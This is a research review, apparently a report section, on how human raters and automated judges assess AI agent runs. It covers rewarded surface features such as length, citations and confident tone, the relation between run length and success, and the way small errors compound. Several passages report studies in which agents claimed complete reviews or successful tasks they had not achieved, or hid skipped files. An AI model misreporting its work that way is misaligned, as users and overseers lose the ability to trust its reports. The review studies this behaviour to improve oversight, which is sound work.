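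The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 at both low and high levels of autonomy. They argue that an approval checkpoint would miss some of these failures. But the comparison doesn't test approval itself, because the high-autonomy group includes both users who only approve what an agent proposes and users who delegate the whole task. The low-autonomy group includes many conversations with chatbots and voice assistants.

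Neither study can provide a failure rate, because neither includes the runs that went well. Reports don't even reliably show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people judging each category. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many of these users had experienced it. For example, excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the reported failures, but 13 of 16 people had encountered it.

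Reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The 73 users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice, so the cases most often missing are probably those in which a user approved every action and never learned that the result was wrong.

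## Which visible features of agent work do raters reward?

People tend to prefer answers that are longer, cite more sources and sound more certain, and at least part of this preference is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Nearly all the evidence comes from chat answers. Studies of agents mostly measure whether agents describe their own work accurately, and they find that agents often claim to have run checks they skipped and to have succeeded at tasks they failed.

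### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same. The 179 participants read questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers generated nine explanations per answer, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Each participant saw one version of a given question.

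Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, so the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't.

Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

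These participants had little besides length to judge by. Most lacked the specialist knowledge that the multiple-choice questions required, and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The explanations also came from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Every answer, right or wrong, came with explanations of all three lengths, so length did not indicate whether an answer was correct, but participants had no way of knowing that. If longer explanations usually accompany better answers elsewhere, trusting them more may be a reasonable habit, even though it failed in this experiment.

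### Citations

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users tended to prefer longer responses and those with more citations, which look like evidence because a reader could follow them. The study covers about 12,650 votes on a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and picked the better response. In a statistical model that estimates a response's chance of winning from its features, the coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations.

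These advantages are modest. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit ahead in citations would win an otherwise even comparison about 55% of the time, and a response one unit longer would win about 58% of the time.

A language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and judged whether they supported the claims. Users favoured supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes. Perhaps few users opened the links, though votes alone can't show this.

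The votes also can't show that citations caused the preference. A model that retrieves more web pages has more to cite, but it may also find better information. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its contests when it could take in a large amount of search results and 57.6% when limited to a medium amount. But reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, did best overall while citing fewer sources than comparable models, so citations weren't the main thing users cared about.

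People can be confident in wrong judgments even after reading the source text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieved passages made them more confident than explanations did, whether they were right or wrong.

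### Reports of completed checks

An agent can also look thorough by reporting that it read every file or confirmed every requirement. In a small study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people approved wrong results more confidently when the display marked requirements as met.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Twelve models made 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and the researchers checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. The check was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agents' reports with this record. The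 researchers had planted defects in the files so they could measure what each review missed.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

At most 366 of the 775 claims of a complete review (47%) were true, because only 366 agents opened all the files. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

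The claim of a complete review might still be useful if reviews that include it find more defects than reviews that admit gaps. Reviews with the claim missed about 46% of the defects, assuming that every agent that opened all the files made it, while reviews that admitted gaps missed 77%. This difference may reflect the task more than the honesty of the report, because the published percentages pool all five tasks and admissions were more common on the mathematical proofs, where defects were generally harder to find. The same problem affects the comparison between false claims and complete reviews.

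Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work. No users read the reports, so the study doesn't show how many people would have believed them.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on assertive language in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

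The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, but the crowdworkers reported more, apparently because the hesitant tone made them suspect errors that weren't there.

However, the instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

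People gave higher overall quality ratings to answers they perceived as more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive. Refusals may also contribute to the correlation, because the cautious instruction raised their share from 3.5% to 24%, and in a related experiment they lowered ratings more than any other kind of error.

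The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it varied the model's stated certainty but not the answer. Participants were clearly more confident in an answer presented as "sure" than in one presented as "somewhat sure", and least confident in one presented as "not sure".

Responding to stated certainty makes sense if it is informative, and here it could have been. The probability that the model internally assigned to its answer separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants who read ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because recognising a doubtful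 answer doesn't reveal the correct one.

### How well agents judge their own success

Whether users should trust an agent's confident report depends on how often the agent makes one after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined this in 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The customers were simulated, and a run counted as a success if the database ended up in the required state. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs by wording, treating phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time.

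The last column below estimates, from the published figures, how often an agent's claim of success is true. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that every successful run ended with such a claim.

| Type of service | Runs that succeeded | Failed runs that claimed success | Chance of success after a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | At most 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | At most 88% |
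| Telecom | 89% | 3% | At most 99.6% |

A claim of success from the airline agent is evidence that the task succeeded, with a likelihood ratio of up to about 2.2. Even so, there is at least a one in nine chance that the customer doesn't have the booking or refund the agent described. False claims were far rarer in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Advani suggests that the customer's ability to check may discourage false claims, but cautions that one type of service isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

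The rates also range from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a user who has learned to trust one agent's reports can't assume that another's are equally reliable.

In a second set of tasks, involving everyday apps such as email and shopping, agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a record. These runs came from older models, and Advani left out two types of agent that always recorded "success" when they finished, because their reports contained no information.

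Agents are also overconfident when they estimate their chances of success as a number. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the run tended to separate successes from failures better than those made after it, though the difference wasn't always significant. The confidence an agent expresses in its final message, which users are most likely to read, may therefore be less informative than its confidence before it started.

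*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate but still helped to rank runs by how likely they were to succeed. A user could therefore reasonably give more attention to a run with 70% confidence than to one with 95%, without taking either number literally.

Premature claims of completion can be rare. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the software ended a run if the agent left out a required progress marker or prematurely claimed to have finished. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs and premature claims only 1.6%. The second figure may be low partly because an agent whose run had already ended over a missing marker couldn't go on to make a premature claim.

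### Displayed effort

An agent can show its effort through a long list of searches, a growing count of opened files, or several subagents (helpers that each handle part of the task) working at once. None of the experiments with people described above varied the number of displayed tool calls while keeping the result the same, so they can't show whether people would approve more often of an agent that looks busier. Greater visible effort might even lower ratings, since participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study complained about the length of the agent's record.

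Advani reports that language models acting as judges treat long sequences of actions as a sign that the task is complete. The judges saw only lists of tool calls from the app tasks and had to say whether the agent had finished. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the study didn't vary the length of the lists, and every run in this comparison had failed. The published scores measure how well the judges' ratings distinguished failures the agent had admitted from failures it had reported as successes. A judge that correctly answered "not finished" every time, with the same confidence, would therefore score no better than chance.

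Visible effort can accompany better work, however. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents increased the share of reviews that opened every file. But when agents using subagents still skipped files, their reports hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A user who sees several subagents at work thus has some reason to expect a more complete review, but no reason to trust the final report more. (Whether longer runs with more tool calls succeed more often is a separate question.)

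### Behaviour that looks clumsy

People may also reject effective behaviour because of how it looks. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked five volunteers to compare short animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. They labelled each clip with its return, the total reward the simulator gave for the movements. They report that in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, and suggest that high-scoring movements can look "clumsy or indirect".

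This is weak evidence that people reward appearance over success. Cao and colleagues mention the result in an appendix without giving the number of volunteers or comparisons, and "clumsy" is their own explanation, not one recorded from the volunteers. Each clip also covered only about a tenth of an attempt, so a low-scoring clip could have come from an attempt that later succeeded. In that case, the volunteers' choices may have reflected the robot's progress better than the score did.

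The volunteers could see the scores, though the researchers intended them only as a guide for close cases. So people may judge a movement by how it looks even when they have a measure of its quality. Raters might likewise mark down a software agent for taking an awkward but effective route, such as editing a configuration file by hand because the settings menu is broken.

### From chat answers to agents

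In the strongest experiments on human judgment, people judged chat answers, while most measurements of false reports were made on agents, without human raters. Together, they suggest that people would reward agents for unfounded claims of thoroughness or success. This assumes that people judge an agent's work roughly as they judge a chat answer.

Findings about trivia answers might not apply to agents, partly because an agent's result is often easier to check. A user can open a file or look in a shopping cart, whereas the people who judged trivia answers had nothing to consult. But people sometimes skip even easy checks, as happened with the incomplete pizza order in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study.

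Length may also affect users differently in agent work than in chat. A 100-word chat explanation takes less than a minute to read, but an agent's record can run to many pages. Users may skip most of it, and extra length could then annoy them without making them more confident.

An agent's record also contains text that the model didn't write. Test results, for example, come from the testing software and are stronger evidence than a model's explanation of its own answer. The final message usually contains only the model's own words, so the findings on chat answers probably apply best there. *Search Arena* falls between chat and agent work, because its models used a search tool but users compared their written responses.

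### Real evidence or mere presentation?

Some of these features do indicate good work. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in more complex language, and the airline agents were more likely to have succeeded when they claimed success. But raters may give these features too much weight, or respond just as strongly when a claim is false or a feature is irrelevant.

Researchers could test which features raters reward by showing people the same task and result with different presentations. They could use several runs of one task, with tests having already established which runs succeeded. One group of participants would see a run's final message with a sentence saying that the agent ran the tests, and another group would see the same message without it. If the sentence raises approval of both right and wrong results, it makes people more trusting without helping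 them judge the results.

This comparison shows how strongly people respond to the sentence. To judge how strongly they should respond, researchers also need to know how often it occurs in successful and failed runs. Suppose it appears in 90% of an agent's successful runs and 60% of its failed runs on the same task. Its likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so seeing it should raise the estimated chance of success from 50% to 60%. If adding the sentence raises people's average estimate from 50% to 75%, they are treating it as though the ratio were 3.

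Steyvers and colleagues have done the first half of this test for chat answers. Advani ran a similar test on agents, using automatic judges instead of people. Rewriting honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success changed the judges' verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, although the runs themselves were unchanged. Advani describes the agent test as preliminary.

Testing the effect of displayed effort would need a slightly different design, because inventing extra tool calls would make the record of the run inaccurate. Researchers could show one group all 20 tool calls from a run and another group only the last five, telling both groups when the record is incomplete. Both groups would judge the same result and see only calls the agent had made.

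## Do longer runs and more tool calls signal success or failure?

Run length is a weak signal of success or failure, and its direction depends on which runs are compared. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones when one agent attempts many tasks, but successful runs tend to be slightly longer when many agents attempt the same task. Differences between tasks and between agents can produce both patterns, even if longer runs are no more or less likely to succeed for a given agent on a given task.

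### Failed coding runs are longer on average

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A run succeeds if the agent's fix passes the benchmark's tests. The study used two subsets of the benchmark, Lite and Verified, the second of which contains tasks that people had checked were solvable.

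| Agent | Subset | Average steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | +12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | +18.5% |
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | +31.0% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | +50.7% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | +56.6% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | +82.5% |

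The totals are high because the researchers counted each thought, action and result as a separate step.

Successful and failed runs overlap a great deal in length. SWE-agent's failures on Lite were 20 steps longer on average, but the standard deviation was about 55 steps among successes and 58 among failures. Successful OpenHands runs on Verified took 18 to 295 steps, and failed ones took 24 to 297.

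Those nearly identical maximums probably come from a limit on run length. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) reports that OpenHands allows at most 100 rounds of thought, action and result, which would make 300 steps. An agent that is still looking for a fix when it reaches the limit will usually fail, so the limit adds some very long runs to the failures.

*ReCast* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more recent collection of 2,540 runs, almost all by three models. Failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2, and failed runs were longer for each of the three models. The pattern is less consistent outside coding. In Fan and colleagues' data, failed runs were longer than successful ones on GAIA but shorter on BFCL.

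### The association reverses within tasks

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested whether task difficulty explains why failed runs tend to be longer. The study analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all the agents attempted all 500 tasks. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context.

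They first compared the lengths of each agent's successful and failed runs across all tasks, using a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Failed runs were longer on average for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. The published effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen failed run was longer than a randomly chosen successful one about 59% to 78% of the time, depending on the agent.

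This comparison doesn't control for difficulty. All 19 agents took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, and an agent's failures include more of those tasks. The failures may therefore be longer only because the tasks were harder.

The second comparison is between runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. For each task, Mehtiyev and Assunção averaged the lengths of the successful runs and of the failed runs, then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one group tended to be longer. The successful runs did, the opposite of the first comparison. They averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%).

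This comparison does not control for the agent, since the successes and failures on a task come from different agents. If the agents that succeed more often also tend to take more steps, successful runs will be longer on most tasks. The comparison also gives every task equal weight, even a task that 18 agents solved and where only one run failed.

### How both patterns can arise without any effect of length

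An invented example shows how the two results fit together. A strong agent and a weak agent each attempt an easy task and a hard task 100 times. All runs in the same cell of the table take the same number of steps, so run length has no relation to success within a cell.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps; 90 succeed, 10 fail | 60 steps; 50 succeed, 50 fail |
| Weak agent | 25 steps; 60 succeed, 40 fail | 50 steps; 10 succeed, 90 fail |

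The strong agent's average lengths over both tasks are:

successes: (90 × 30 + 50 × 60) ÷ 140 ≈ 40.7 steps

failures: (10 × 30 + 50 × 60) ÷ 60 = 55 steps

The same calculation gives the other averages.

| Runs compared | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, both tasks | 40.7 | 55.0 |
| Weak agent, both tasks | 28.6 | 42.3 |
| Easy task, both agents | 28.0 | 26.0 |
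| Hard task, both agents | 58.3 | 53.6 |

For each agent, failed runs are longer because most of them come from the hard task, where every run is long. Within each task, successful runs are longer because most of them come from the strong agent, which takes more steps whether it succeeds or fails.

The example doesn't show that length has no effect in practice. If every failure took one more step than a success by the same agent on the same task, successes would still be longer on average on both tasks (28.0 steps against 27.0, and 58.3 against 54.6). If every failure took six more steps, failures would be longer in all four comparisons. The reversal Mehtiyev and Assunção found is therefore compatible with failed attempts being somewhat longer than successful ones, somewhat shorter or the same length once both the agent and the task are fixed.

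Because nearly every agent attempted every task, researchers could adjust for both agent and task by comparing each run's length with the length expected from that agent's and that task's averages. In the example, the strong agent always takes 20% more steps than the weak one, and the hard task always takes twice as many as the easy one. Agent and task therefore predict the length of every run exactly, so no difference in length remains that could be related to success or failure. In real data, however, a task may be unusually hard for one particular agent, which then takes more steps than expected and fails. Researchers using this adjustment would mistake the effect of that difficulty for an effect of length.

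### What a user can learn from a long run

The length of a run can still help a user who doesn't know how hard her task is for the agent. Suppose she gives the strong agent a task that is equally likely to be the easy one or the hard one. Its chance of success starts at 70%. If it is still working after 30 steps, the task must be the hard one, and the chance falls to 50%. With the weak agent, the chance starts at 35% and falls to 10% if it is still working after step 25. The same number of steps can therefore imply different chances of success for different agents, so the user needs to know how many steps hers normally takes.

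Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping long runs early could reduce the computation wasted on attempts that will fail. In the example, stopping the strong agent after 40 steps would prevent 50 failures but also 50 successes, because it would end every attempt at the hard task. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how much computation a long run uses and how valuable a success is.

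The possible reductions in computation on hopeless tasks also look modest. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the 55 tasks no agent solved used 12.4% of all computation. Those tasks are 11% of the benchmark, so attempts at them used about 13% more computation than the average run.

Failures can also be short. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, the Qwen agent's failed runs averaged 48.5 minutes, and Qwen ran out of time or other budget in 37.3% of its attempts. The Haiku agent's failed runs averaged 7.7 minutes, and Haiku never ran out of budget. A time limit that caught most of Qwen's failures would probably miss most of Haiku's.

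Making runs shorter does not necessarily make an agent better. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) compares several ways of training an agent by trial and error. With the standard method, failed training runs were about 42% longer than successful ones, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process). One alternative method cut the average length of a training run by 40.8%, but the resulting agent performed worse.

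### When agents edit and how much they test

An agent's actions may matter more than the number of steps it takes. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that each took 32 steps on the same bug. One read the code first, tried several fixes that failed and eventually got a passing test. The other edited the code in its first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end.

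To see whether such habits go with success in general, they calculated how three behaviours correlate with an agent's overall success rate.

| Behaviour | Correlation with the agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation (running tests or reproducing the bug) | +0.50 |

These correlations are across 19 agents, so they show that agents which read before editing tend to solve more tasks. They don't show that a given agent is more likely to succeed on runs where it reads first. The three least successful agents all used the same scaffold with older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). Newer models may read more before editing and also write better fixes, without the extra reading making the fixes better.

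The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few agents. A correlation of 0.50 across 19 agents has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.78. The first two rows aren't independent of each other, because an agent that edits late necessarily spends little of its first ten steps on edits. An agent that combined the Trae scaffold with a Doubao model is an exception to the third row. It spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation, yet solved 78% of the tasks.

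Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that monitoring software could flag runs in which the agent starts editing too soon. But they also found that each of the six agents they examined started editing at nearly the same point whether the fix was small or large. Claude 3 Opus began immediately, while Claude 4 Sonnet with OpenHands waited until about the tenth step. A warning about early edits would therefore go off in almost every Claude 3 Opus run, including the successful ones. It would mostly indicate which agent was running, which the user already knows.

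*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) looks at individual runs on command-line tasks that can take up to three hours. Runs with more file-editing commands tended to score higher, and runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. These associations pool different models and tasks, so differences in task difficulty and model ability could also explain them. Among the 800 runs that failed after using the full three hours, neither measure reliably showed which agent had made more progress.

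### Tool calls and tests within each agent

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) compared each agent's successful runs with its failed runs. In nearly all of the benchmark's 199 tasks, the agent must add a feature to Scorch, a program that generates fast code for calculations on large arrays of numbers. A run succeeds if every test passes afterwards, including the tests the agent wrote.

| Agent | Success rate | Extra tool calls in failed runs | Median edits, successful runs | Median edits, failed runs |
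|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 64.8% | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Codex 5.5 | 58.8% | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.7% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 | 38.7% | 23 | 6 | 13 |
| Codex 5.3 | 36.2% | 30 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 31.7% | 48 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 5 | 11 | 12 |

Claude 4.7 made 69 tool calls on average whether it succeeded or failed, so the number of calls is a poor predictor of whether its runs succeed. Gemini 3.1 made 66 in successful runs and 115 in failed ones. The Codex agents also made more calls when they failed, mostly to read and search files.

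Yan and Kjolstad tried to distinguish two explanations for the longer failures. An agent may revise its work repeatedly without success, or the tasks it fails may need more work. They reasoned that repeated revision should increase both the size of the final change and the number of edits, while a larger task might increase only the size. By this test, the Codex agents seem to have revised more in their failed runs. Qwen3's failed changes were about 1.6 times as large as its successful ones, with almost the same number of edits, which suggests larger tasks. The test is rough, since a larger task can also require more edits.

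Like the first comparison by Mehtiyev and Assunção, this one holds the agent fixed but not the task. Claude 4.7's equal averages could mean that it takes about as many steps on hard tasks as on easy ones. They could also mean that two effects cancel out, for instance if harder tasks make its runs longer but it stops sooner when it is failing.

Within each agent, runs that used pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, succeeded about as often as runs that didn't. The other study found a positive correlation between validation and success across agents. Both findings can hold if better agents test more but each agent tests about as much when it fails as when it succeeds.

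The TensorBench result is also weak evidence about whether testing helps, because every task description told the agents not to run the tests. Only 33 of Claude 4.7's 129 successful runs used pytest. Testing should help in this benchmark, since the tests that decide the outcome are in the repository where the agent is working. An agent that ran all of them at the end would usually see whether it was about to fail. In one failed run, 52 of the 53 tests that Claude 4.7 had added passed, and the remaining one exposed a mistake in how the new feature handled high-precision numbers. The agents that ran pytest may have run only some of the tests, or run them mainly when they were already having trouble.

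### Agents with similar success can work very differently

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined how differently agents with similar success rates work. Their 143,209 coding runs cover 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. A rule-based program classified each tool call as, for example, a search, an edit or a test. The program's main classification agreed with the consensus of six language models on 82.4% of sampled calls.

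In the study, 60 pairs of agents used the same scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. The agents in every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures, which included the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and the number of test runs. In 58 pairs, they differed on at least three.

Runs of the same agent also vary, so the researchers checked how often such differences arise by chance. They randomly split an agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared the halves in the same way. The halves differed on at least three measures in only 0.78% of splits. Almost all of the pairs therefore differed by more than ordinary variation between runs. However, the matching used only overall success rates, so the agents in a pair may have solved different tasks.

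Three case studies avoid that problem because, in each, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same scaffold and solved the same task in all five attempts.

| Task | Actions per run, Opus 5 | Actions per run, GPT-5.6 Sol | Test runs, Opus 5 | Test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypsa-1653 | 62.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| ytmusicapi-909 | 67.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| lsdb-1349 | 69.8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

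In the cases Badertdinov and Golubev chose as illustrations, Opus 5 took three to six times as many actions as GPT-5.6 Sol without succeeding more often. The contrast is similar across their panel of 110 tasks, where Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. A run of 40 actions would therefore be shorter than average for Opus 5 but about three times the average for GPT-5.6 Sol.

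Part of the difference comes from how much each agent does per action. On the second task, GPT-5.6 Sol read up to 800 lines of a file with one command, while Opus 5 made a series of narrow searches. Because the amount of work per tool call varies, counting calls can make one agent look more thorough than another that has read just as much.

Settings also change the length of a run. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at low reasoning effort and 54.4 at extra high. More than half of the increase came from exploration and reading, while the number of times it ran tests barely changed. A user comparing the lengths of two runs would first need to check that both used the same setting.

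### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

None of the four large studies of coding runs described above compares successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task, which would hold the agent and the difficulty fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, as did Yan and Kjolstad. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared successes and failures across different tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev had five runs per task for many of their agents, but averaged over them before comparing agents.

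Mixed results are common enough to make the comparison possible. In *ScienceIDE*, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

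*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) pairs passing and failing attempts in this way. In its engineering tasks, 111 of 124 pairs came from a single model, as did all 48 pairs in its research tasks. The paper uses each pair to find the decision where the two attempts diverged, then turns that decision into a question about which option was better. Researchers could also use such pairs to compare the lengths of passing and failing attempts.

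*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how consistently agents behave when they repeat a task. Where agents tended to call the same tools in the same order on every attempt, they gave the right answer 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% where they didn't. Variation in the details they passed to those tools was not significantly related to correctness. It might therefore make sense to run a task several times and trust the result if the agent uses the same sequence of tools each time.

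But the link between consistency and correctness also depends on difficulty, as *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows with 8,000 runs by four models. On easy tasks, three of the models were right more often when they behaved consistently, by 7 to 17 percentage points. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right more than 90% of the time either way. On hard tasks the relation reversed, and the answer was wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently. An agent can make the same mistake every time, so a user who doesn't know how hard the task is can't safely treat consistency as a sign of success.

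To compare lengths, researchers could start with the runs that Badertdinov and Golubev have published. For each combination of agent and task with mixed results (at least one success and one failure), researchers would subtract the average length of the successes from that of the failures, then average these differences over all such combinations. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times, succeeding in 38, 41 and 47 steps and failing in 44 and 60. Its failures average 52 steps and its successes 42, a difference of 10. An agent that succeeds half the time will have mixed results in about 94% of sets of five attempts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time will have them in about 41%.

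A reviewer watching a run knows only how long it has lasted so far, so the useful figure for her is the share of runs still going at that step that end in success. In the example, all five attempts are still going at step 30, so the chance of success remains 60%. At step 45, one attempt that will succeed and one that will fail are still going, so the chance is 50%. The length of the run clearly points to failure only after step 47.

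## How do reasonable steps add up to a failed task?

A run can fail even when almost every step deserves approval. One bad step in fifty, or an early assumption that nobody checks, may be enough. An agent can also carry out the wrong plan competently, or skip something the task needed, which leaves a reviewer nothing to reject. Most of the evidence comes from people who examined failed runs afterwards, so it shows how failures arise better than how many a reviewer would have caught.

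### A small error rate over many steps

Suppose that every step has a 2% chance of containing an error that ruins the run. The chance that 50 steps all avoid such an error is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the agent repairs three errors in four, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to:

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

| Steps in the run | Chance of success, no errors repaired | Chance of success, three in four repaired |
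|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% |

In the version without repairs, a failed run of 50 steps contains about 1.6 fatal errors on average, so 97% of its steps are sound. Even a reviewer who judged each step correctly would approve nearly all of them. If she never objected to a sound step but missed half of the fatal errors, she would approve every step in about 60% of all runs, and 40% of those approved runs would fail.

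The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that an error at one step makes errors at the others no more or less likely. Whether real agents fit these assumptions depends on when their errors occur and how often they recover.

### An early assumption that nobody checks

Zhao and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on both points. They ran seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. Their data include 610 successful runs as well as the 1,184 failed runs already discussed.

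The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive error typically came at step 7, about a quarter of the way through. After that error, the median failed run stayed recoverable for one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no step left to correct it, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. "Recoverable" here describes what happened in the run, since the annotators couldn't know whether a different response would have saved it later.

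The most common type of decisive error, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work to the repository. Someone approving these steps would have seen a sensible command, an empty response and then competently written web pages.

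Another agent misread an error message while setting up a shared folder and a user group. It had joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first had created the folder. The second used "sudo", a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and the system returned an error because it couldn't find sudo. The error implied that the folder already existed in the right place, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually built the folder somewhere else and carefully set up the access rules there.

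Overall, the researchers attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to the agent misusing information it had, and 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill. Most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment. A reviewer sees the same information as the agent, so she could catch errors of the first kind, but she may read an empty response the same way the agent did.

Once a run was past recovery, only 18% of agents stopped soon afterwards.

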